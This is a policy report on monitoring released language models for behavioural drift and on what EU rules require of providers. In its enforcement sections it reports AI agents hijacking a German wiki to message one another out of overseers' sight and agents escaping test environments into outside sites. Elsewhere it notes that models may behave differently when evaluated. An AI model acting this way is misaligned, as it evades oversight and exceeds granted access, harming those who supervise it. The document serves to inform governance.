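# Monitoring the behaviour of language models after release: what the rules require and what a long-context standard would need

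## What it means to monitor a released model's behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it is given. Companies release these models as chatbots, which hold conversations, and as agents, which carry out tasks by searching the web, editing files or operating other software. Developers usually test a model before release, for example on how it answers someone who mentions suicide. After release, developers keep changing the product, people use it in ways that testers did not try, and some conversations run to hundreds of messages. Any of these can make the model behave differently from how it did in the tests.

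Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how an AI system behaves in real use, by any method and by anyone. The term is deliberately broad. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also counts "any type of measurement". EU law uses a narrower term, post-market monitoring, for the monitoring that a provider must do after placing a product or model on the market. Observers hope to find behavioural stability, a descriptive rather than legal term for the degree to which a model keeps behaving as it did when someone assessed it. People disagree about whether current laws, codes and standards require anyone to check for it, and about what a test of behaviour over very long conversations should contain.

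### What the user is talking to

The model itself is a large set of numbers, called weights, which stay the same while people use it. The company running the service adds other components, and the replies users receive depend on the weights and those components.

A released model's behaviour can depend, in quite specific ways, on its system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of every conversation. The software developer Simon Willison noticed, for instance, that the prompt for the chatbot Claude Fable 5 had the model give an abusive user one warning before ending the conversation, and that its successor's prompt no longer encouraged the model to end such conversations at all. Anthropic revises these instructions from time to time, according to its *System prompts*, but publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models. Some chats, including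 all those with web search switched on, use unpublished versions. The revisions also don't apply to the application programming interface (API), through which other companies build the same models into their own products.

A model does not remember a conversation from one turn (a user message and the reply) to the next. At each turn, the software sends it the whole exchange so far, along with the system prompt and any documents or search results. All of this has to fit in the context window, the most text the model can take into account at once. Developers measure that text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, for the company's current models. When a conversation outgrows the window, a chat service can drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary, a step engineers call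 compaction. If a user disclosed suicidal thoughts in the fifth message, the model may much later receive only a summary of that disclosure, or nothing of it.

Some products add a memory outside the context window. Anthropic explains in a developer guide that agents can write notes to storage and consult them in later sessions. OpenAI uses a related method for safety in ChatGPT. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the service keeps for a limited time so that later chats can take them into account.

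Companies also filter conversations with classifiers, which are small AI models that scan for particular content. On Claude's own website, Anthropic uses one to display a banner with helplines when a conversation turns to suicide or self-harm. ChatGPT's classifiers can block a reply, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A model may therefore produce a bad reply that no user receives.

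Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an idea of how much these layers matter. The bare model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm. In simulated conversations of several turns, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of cases (±14 points). With the website's system prompt added, this rose to 94% (±7 points). The first multi-turn result describes the model and the second describes the product, so a rule that requires "safe behaviour" has to specify which of the two it covers.

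The 99.3% figure is a share of single replies, while the 60% figure is a share of whole conversations, and one lapse is enough to fail a conversation. The gap between them therefore doesn't measure how much longer conversations worsen the model's behaviour. A model that gave safe replies 99% of the time throughout a conversation, with lapses falling at random, would get through 50 replies without a lapse in only about 60% of conversations (0.99 to the power of 50 is 0.605), even though its behaviour never worsened.

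Several organisations may share responsibility for monitoring. The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work or service. A start-up that builds a counselling app on another company's model and sells it under its own name is the provider of the app but not of the model. It has to write its own system prompt. A clinic that uses the app with its patients is a deployer.

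### Three ways to depart from the tests

The most familiar cause is that the company changes something. Drift between versions is a change in behaviour over calendar time, whether from an update to the model, a new system prompt or a fault in how the company serves it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January and February 2026 list several such changes to GPT-5.2, none of which altered the model's name. The company reduced the model's reasoning time and, in doing so, accidentally lowered a second setting, which it corrected 25 days later. It also rewrote a system prompt to make the default personality more conversational. When it withdrew GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued automatically with newer models, so a user could begin a conversation with one model and finish it with another.

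Developers who build on the API have some protection, because they can often select a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model. They can also choose a name whose underlying model changes, such as OpenAI's *chat-latest*, which points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT is currently using. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that a new Claude model had regressed in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and that the company had dealt with most of the problem by rewriting the website's system prompt. Anyone using the model through the API without that prompt would still have had the regression.

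A model's behaviour can also differ from its test results when the company changes nothing but people start using it for new purposes. As ChatGPT spread, OpenAI saw users turn to it for "deeply personal decisions" as well as for search, coding and writing. A test set of coding and search questions would still give accurate results for those uses, but it would contain few conversations about personal decisions.

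Drift within a conversation is a change in a model's behaviour as one conversation or agent task grows longer, even though the model itself has not changed. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that ChatGPT might handle a user's first mention of suicidal intent properly, by referring the person to a helpline, and yet much later in the same conversation give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Expert reviewers working for Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Fable 5.1, which sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, though they did not find the pattern pervasive.

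The effect of conversation length is hard to study because a longer conversation contains more tokens and also gives the model more information about the person. A question about medicine doses that looks ordinary on its own means something else after the person has spent an hour expressing despair, so the same words may be harder to answer well at turn 200 than at turn 1. To separate the two effects, researchers can give a model the same test item at short and long context and compare the results. The model's long-context robustness is how closely those results match.

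### How to look, and what to look for

Testing before release gives the most control, and testers can concentrate on rare and dangerous situations without anyone getting hurt. For the multi-turn tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had policy experts write a persona, goals and tactics for an imaginary person, whom a second Claude model then played. A model in this role is called a simulated user, and a model that does the scoring is called a judge model. But Rao and colleagues point out that a model may answer the same input differently on different occasions, that real users vary far more than any test set, and that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them, so they may behave differently in use.

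Repeated testing after release runs the same test items on the live service at intervals. It is well suited to detecting drift between versions because the items stay the same when the product changes. It will detect drift within a conversation only if some of the items are long, and it will catch new uses only if the testers hear of them and write new items.

One way to monitor a released model is to examine how people actually use it. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content. This monitoring is difficult because the content it looks for can be rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain any indication of suicidal thoughts or intent. In a million messages, a detector that caught 99% of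 those and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would produce 495 correct alarms and nearly 10,000 false ones. This kind of monitoring also needs access to private conversations, which usually only the companies have.

Incident reporting depends on someone suffering a harm, connecting it with the chatbot and reporting it. It can reveal failures that no tester imagined, but only after they have caused harm.

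An observer must also choose whether to measure a model's capability, which is what it is able to do, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) show that the two need different mathematical models. In the standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a is the sharpness of the transition between failing and succeeding, and σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. More ability therefore never lowers the probability of success. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product to peak at 1. Success is then likely only when θ, now the strength of the tendency, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit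 u.

Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average, but a reckless chooser goes for the $500 and an over-cautious one takes the $10. Similarly, a chatbot that is not cautious enough about suicide supplies details of methods, while one that is too cautious turns away a worried parent or a researcher. Anthropic therefore reports both the rate of harmless replies and the rate of refusing harmless requests.

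Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four propensities. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either alone. One of the four propensities was a preference for red over blue, which has little to do with counselling, so their method of measurement is more applicable here than their numbers. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents under pressure with dangerous tools available, is closer to questions of safety. Its results suggest that general capability is largely independent of the propensity to act safely. If so, showing that a model knows how to respond to a person in crisis is weak evidence that it will do so late in a long conversation.

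### The test case

Applying different sets of rules to one hypothetical case makes them easier to compare, since they use very different terms. A company develops a model and runs a general-purpose chatbot on it. In March the chatbot passes its safety checks. By June, 99% of its responses to users at risk of self-harm are safe in short conversations, and 90% are safe after 200 turns. Nobody has reported an injury.

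These percentages are for single responses at a given point in the conversation, so the fall is a real deterioration, not the accumulation of chances described above. Unsafe responses have become ten times as common, rising from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100. If one in a hundred of the relevant responses came that late in a conversation, the overall average would fall only from 99% to 98.9%. The example doesn't require an extremely long conversation, since 200 turns of 300 words each come to about 80,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the largest context windows now available.

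The numbers are invented but not far from published ones. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations about self-harm and suicide that it had selected for difficulty. It also estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1,500 per million, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

The June figures don't show whether an update in April introduced the weakness or whether it was already there in March and no check was long enough to find it. The difference may matter in law, because a weakness introduced in April would mean the product has changed since its assessment, while one already there in March would mean the assessment was incomplete.

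For any law, code or standard, we can then ask whether anyone must look for a fault, whether anyone must be told about it, and whether anyone must fix it. These questions need separate answers because a duty to report that begins with an injury does not cover a fault that has not yet injured anyone, and a duty to repair known faults is of little use if nobody has to search for them.

There are three main views on whether the existing rules are good enough. The first is that the duty already exists, at least under EU law and for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The second is that existing duties are too general, and that the law still lacks a specific obligation to test for changes of this kind after release. The third is that governments should not impose mandates until researchers can measure such changes reliably.

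Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk to accept while the science matures, but much of it is about facts. Do released models change enough between versions for a safety test to go out of date? Does behaviour worsen over long conversations when testers hold the test item constant, and does this still happen in the newest models? Can anyone detect changes of this size in such rare events without reading many private conversations? Someone who answered yes to the first two questions and no to the last would have reason to want a duty to monitor, and also to doubt that any company could yet carry it out.

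## The view that EU law already requires it for the most capable models

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, believes existing rules can deal even with AI systems that go rogue, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). One article of the Act and a code of practice that adds detail determine whether the rules also oblige a company to check that its chatbot stays safe through a long conversation.

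### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

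The word "monitoring" does not appear among these duties, but supporters can derive a duty to monitor from the requirement that providers deal with risks from a model's use as well as from its development and release. People use a model for months or years after release, often in ways the provider did not foresee, so an assessment made only before release can only predict the risks of use. A critic could reply that EU lawmakers wrote express duties to monitor high-risk AI systems and report incidents involving them, in Articles 72 and 73, and chose not to write an express duty to monitor here.

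The Code of Practice largely answers that critic. Article 55 lets providers rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard is available. Independent experts drafted the relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, over nine months, and the European Commission published it in 2025. Regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules. Companies that sign the code commit to assessing systemic risks continuously throughout a model's life. They do this partly through quick evaluations at trigger points they choose, which can be dates, and partly through post-market monitoring from release until they withdraw the model.

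Under Measure 3.5, signatories monitor a model by gathering information about its "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". An affordance is something the model's surroundings make possible, such as the use of tools. A company that runs its own chatbot on its own model must monitor the model as part of that chatbot. Monitoring only the bare model isn't enough, because it may behave very differently from the product, as the results for Claude Fable 5.1 showed.

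The measure gives eleven examples of methods, including collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report faults, watching public forums for patterns of use, logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and supporting independent research. Signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The only exception is for models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules on security and disclosure, and it can ordinarily delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. An outside evaluator could use this access to run simulated conversations of 200 turns and publish the results, even if the company had never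 run such a test. The access does not extend to real users' conversations.

### When a company has to look again

Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report. The report contains the system prompt, the signatory's reasons for considering the model's systemic risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires the signatory to update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that those reasons have been materially undermined.

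The examples of such grounds fairly closely match the ways in which models behave differently after release than in tests. Drift between versions is a ground for an update if further training materially changes the model's propensities. A material change in how people use the model is another ground. Drift within a conversation is harder to place, because the model stays the same. But signatories must also update the report when developments undermine the external validity of their evaluations or suggest that their assessment was materially inaccurate. Evidence that a model fails in long conversations after passing short tests would seem to qualify.

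The deadline for the update depends on what prompted it. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish a full new risk assessment before users receive the change. If it has discovered a problem in a model already on the market, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update.

For its most capable models, a signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk. Supporters of the view can point to the exemption for unchanged models, since a company cannot know that a propensity has stayed the same unless it has measured it again, but the text does not require proof. And a model can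 count as similarly safe if, among other conditions, there are no *known* differences in its propensities that could materially increase the risk, a condition that a company would meet if it had not looked for differences.

Appendix 3 of the Commission's chapter, on the quality of evaluations, comes closest to requiring tests of long conversations. Evaluations need external validity, meaning that their results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. Testers must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent software and tools. If many users hold conversations of 200 turns, a test made up of single messages represents their use poorly, and a company that knows how people use its chatbot would struggle to defend it. This is probably the best textual argument that the duty extends to long contexts, but it applies only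 to the full assessments that companies carry out before release and when they update a Model Report. The quick evaluations at trigger points in between do not have to meet this standard.

Signatories have separate duties when someone suffers harm. Measure 9.3 gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to mental or physical health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The period runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model contributed. Under Measures 9.1 and 9.2, it must also search police reports, news, social media and research papers for incidents, and report any connected pattern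 that its monitoring has detected. A near miss has no reporting deadline, but it can be a ground for updating the Model Report.

### Which risks the monitoring covers

Companies do this monitoring to judge whether systemic risks are acceptable, and the Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory has to consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and the harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Bad replies to a suicidal user do not obviously fit any of these four categories.

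Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on examples that include risks to public mental health. A popular chatbot could plausibly pose such a risk. At the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a service with 100 million weekly users would have 150,000 people a week showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the risk must be "specific" to the capabilities that put a model in this category, and this one is not clearly so, because much weaker models can also give a person in crisis bad advice. The experts who led the drafting asked the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, which would make a broad reading even harder to defend. A supporter of that reading could answer that the danger lies in a chatbot's ability to sustain an intimate conversation for hours, and that the most capable models do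 this best. The company initially decides which reading to adopt when it draws up its list of risks.

Even for risks that clearly qualify, the chapter leaves the length of the tests open. It does not specify a number of tokens or turns, or require companies to compare behaviour at short and long context. The phrase "multi-turn interactions" appears once, in the definition of harmful manipulation, as a setting in which models may be especially persuasive. A company that tested for manipulation only with single messages would therefore need to explain why. For the other three named risks, companies have only the general language of Appendix 3 to guide them. Evaluators must have enough computing power for "sufficiently long" test runs, but the text does not say how long that is.

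The monitoring requirement is similarly loose. Signatories must take the eleven methods into account, but they don't have to use them. Because Measure 3.5 joins capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects with "and/or", a company could even argue that it may choose among them. A company that collected user feedback, paid for bug reports and reran a few automated tests of single messages could plausibly claim to have complied without learning anything about how its model behaves 200 turns into a conversation.

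### How far the Code binds anyone

A company can also decline to sign the Code. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed. Companies that do not sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that their own means of complying are adequate.

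The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, regard the Code as adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm network act legal. But *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the official edition of the chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The duty that binds every provider is therefore the general one in Article 55. The express duty to monitor is in the Code, which a company may replace with something else if the Commission accepts the substitute.

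Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Act's duties for general-purpose models attach to placing a model on the EU market, so it is less clear whether they cover models that a company uses only in-house. This matters especially for long contexts, because an agent that works for days on a company's own research could come to behave very differently from how it did in tests without any customer ever using it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use. The Act applies to providers who put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. But it excludes models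 and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before release.

Pistillo reconciles these provisions by reading the Act to cover internal use unless its sole purpose is scientific research, and to exclude testing before any internal use. The European Commission's explanations also tend to support coverage. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Some purely internal processes are exempt, but the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the obligations can extend to models used in internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights. An agent that only does research on new models could still fall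 outside all of these descriptions.

The uncertainty about whether purely internal use is covered matters less for a public chatbot. As Pistillo points out, that question is separate from what a provider must do before it releases a covered model, and Article 55 and the Code already require measures during development.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require companies to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as "a first tool of choice" and says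 that the AI Office may use its formal powers if those discussions are not enough. Since 10 August, the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* has governed how it evaluates models, appoints independent experts to help and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine. The AI Office could therefore examine how a model behaves after 200 turns without relying on the company's own tests.

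The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it sent formal requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. Companies must answer such requests and risk a fine if they ignore repeated ones. Virkkunen told the news outlet Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the requests covered security, access for outside evaluators and how companies monitor the use of their models after release. She described the requests in similar terms in a speech on 14 October, mentioning "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

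These requests are the best sign so far that the Commission thinks Article 55 requires monitoring after release. They do not show that it expects companies to measure behavioural stability. A company could describe in detail how it catches criminals misusing its chatbot without saying whether the chatbot's own replies have become less safe.

An incident on a German wiki has tested the reporting rules. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this after OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had missed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in a way their developers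 did not intend. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the Commission, confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when the company had sent it.

It is unclear which deadline applied, if any. The agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so the incident is a poor fit for both the five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches and the fifteen-day rule for serious harm. It is also unclear whether the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had placed on the market. Monitoring missed 18,000 posts over two months. A duty to monitor may still have existed, since companies can fail to do what the law requires, but the failure suggests that a duty expressed in such general terms cannot be relied on to produce monitoring that works. A slow decline in the quality of a chatbot's replies would be much harder to notice than a wiki full of messages.

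The Commission may soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Proceedings could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. Both cases concern agents that escaped from test environments during the summer. One of OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and one of Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape in this way, and lawyers have pointed to its exemption for research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure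 to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission proceeds, the cases are likely to clarify what companies must do while testing their models, but probably less about the rules for chatbots already in use.

Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do besides these cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

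### What the Digital Services Act adds for ChatGPT

OpenAI has further duties because ChatGPT is designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services. The strictest part of that law applies to designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires the company to assess the service's systemic risks at least once a year, and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires it to mitigate the risks it finds. Under Article 37, it must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance with these obligations every year. It must later publish the audit report and the results of its risk assessment.

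"Systemic risk" has a broader meaning in this law than in the AI Act. It includes serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being, and the risk does not have to be specific to the most advanced models. The assessment covers the service as people receive it, including its algorithms, so the system prompt and the classifiers count as well as the model. This law therefore fits a chatbot's treatment of suicidal users more naturally than Article 55 does.

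A yearly cycle is slow for a product like this one, though. OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 several times within two months, and such small revisions may not count as new functions with a critical impact. The law also does not mention conversation length. How far it applies depends on how much of ChatGPT counts as the designated service. EU lawmakers wrote these provisions with platforms and search engines in mind, and a private conversation in which the model looks nothing up is not much like using either.

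### The test case under these rules

Suppose the hypothetical chatbot, whose share of safe replies falls from 99% in short conversations to 90% after 200 turns, runs on a model with systemic risk, and its provider has signed the Code.

The provider must monitor the model as part of the chatbot. It has to look for this fault only if it has identified harm to people in crisis as a systemic risk. If it has, the requirement of external validity gives it a strong reason to test long conversations whenever it does a full assessment. Otherwise it can leave the subject out of its monitoring under the Code. Even a provider that monitors this risk might miss the fault, since a tiny fall in the overall average is unlikely to show up in user feedback.

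Whether the provider must tell anyone depends on the same choice, and then on when the weakness arose. Nobody has reported an injury, so no incident deadline applies. If an update in April caused the weakness and materially changed the model's propensities, the provider should have completed a new assessment and updated its Model Report before releasing the update. If the chatbot already had the weakness when it passed its checks in March, the provider need only update the report within a reasonable time after discovering that its assessment was wrong. Before that discovery, it may not even owe the six-monthly update, because the model's propensities have not changed since the last report. The rules are therefore more lenient about a weakness that the first tests missed than about one that an update introduced, although users are equally exposed to both.

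The provider must fix the fault if the systemic risk is no longer acceptable. It must then add safeguards or restrict or withdraw the model, and reassess the risk. But the provider sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the Code does not specify whether 90% would meet them. Once the Commission knew of the risk, it could disagree with the provider and order it to reduce the risk.

If the chatbot were also a designated service under the Digital Services Act, the provider would have to consider users' mental well-being in its yearly assessment, whatever it had decided about systemic risk under the AI Act. An auditor could object that the provider had examined only short conversations. But the assessment might come many months after June.

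A start-up that built a counselling app on the same model would have no duties under the Code, because the safety chapter applies to providers of models and not to those who build systems on them. The start-up's duties to its users depend mainly on the rules for the kind of service it offers.

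## Rules for high-risk uses, medicine, banking and government

The start-up with the counselling app would have further duties if it sold the app as a medical treatment. For medicine, recruitment, lending and some government decisions, EU and US authorities state explicitly that someone should keep monitoring a system after its release, which Article 55 only implies. These rules depend on how a system is used, so a hospital's chatbot can be subject to them while a general chatbot built on the same model is not.

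### High-risk systems under the AI Act

An AI system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. It may be a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an independent body to assess the product. Or its provider may intend it for one of eight listed areas, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation determine the intended purpose, under a definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A chatbot sold for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk, though the same model offered for general conversation normally is not.

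Article 15 of the Act is the closest EU law comes to requiring stable behaviour. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics they used to measure it, which gives later monitoring a baseline. But a lifecycle lasts months or years, and a system could perform consistently from one month to the next while getting worse within every long conversation. Another paragraph of the article fits that problem better, because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, especially those arising from interaction with people.

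These terms are hard to apply to a chatbot. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds that the Act's definition of robustness, and the provisions built on it, are not specific enough. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) checks, article by article, whether an engineering team could implement each technical requirement as written for a system that uses a language model. It identifies seven gaps, including accuracy and robustness in open-ended tasks. A classifier's accuracy has standard measures, such as precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, but for a chatbot somebody first has to decide what a correct reply is. The Act helps a little by defining performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so the share of safe replies to people in crisis would be a natural measure for a counselling product.

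*Article 72* expressly requires a provider to set up a monitoring system, proportionate to the technology and its risks, that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses data on how the high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the high-risk system still complies with the Act's requirements for such systems, including Article 15. The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it in the technical documentation that authorities can inspect.

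Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must check it against requirements that lawmakers chose. This is stricter than the Code of Practice, under which a company monitors the systemic risks it has identified itself. The provider still decides how often to check, how many conversations to examine and whether to analyse long ones separately.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using it, even if nobody has been hurt. However, a clinic that monitors according to the instructions is unlikely to check what happens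 after 200 turns unless the instructions mention long conversations.

Article 73 requires providers to report only serious incidents. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, where suspicion of a link is enough, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A chatbot's provider can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon, so this rule could preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost.

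### When the duties begin

EU lawmakers revised this timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 in the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. The regulation cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay. The European Commission had proposed ending the delay once supporting measures were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

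The amendments also weakened the rule on monitoring plans. The original Article 72 required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026, listing what every plan had to include. The amended article replaces this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027, and the template is voluntary according to the regulation's preamble. Providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out. According to the preamble, the change lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. But a binding list would have been an obvious place to require new tests after an update, or tests at several conversation lengths, and guidance can only recommend them. Providers in the eight areas may also receive the guidance only three months before their duties begin.

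Commentators disagree about whether Articles 72 and 73 already apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both as having applied to providers of some regulated products since 2 August 2026, and the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for Article 73. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give December 2027 and August 2028 for incident reporting.

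Formally, the earlier date is correct. The amended Article 113 keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. But both articles concern only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections contain the rule for classifying systems as high-risk (Article 6) and the requirements a provider would have to check its system against under Article 72.

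Article 111(2), also amended, makes the conclusion firmer. It covers high-risk systems that are already on the market when the requirements start to apply. Apart from the Act's prohibitions, the Act will apply to their operators only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date onwards. Every high-risk system now on sale is in this position. Articles 72 and 73 therefore have almost no practical effect before December 2027 or August 2028, and for a system that stays the same they may have none afterwards either. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

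Few chatbots will stay the same for long. According to the preamble, a system becomes subject to the full set of duties if its design changes significantly after the relevant date, but the regulation does not specify whether a new system prompt or a retrained model counts as a significant change. A provider that wanted to avoid the duties would have a reason to describe its updates as minor.

Two further changes affect monitoring. If one company provides both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it, the AI Office rather than a national authority will usually supervise the system and receive its incident reports. This does not apply to regulated products such as medical devices. If someone turns another company's system into a high-risk one, the original company must tell the new provider about the system's "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access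 for testing. Without this information, a start-up may have no way to learn that the system it has adapted gets worse in long conversations. The original company can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### A ban that names one behaviour

Since 2 December 2026, one part of the July regulation has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply to any AI system, high-risk or not, including those already on the market.

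A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also breaks the ban if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the result, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and "correct observed or reported misuse". The preamble suggests measures such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output, detecting abuse and letting people report it.

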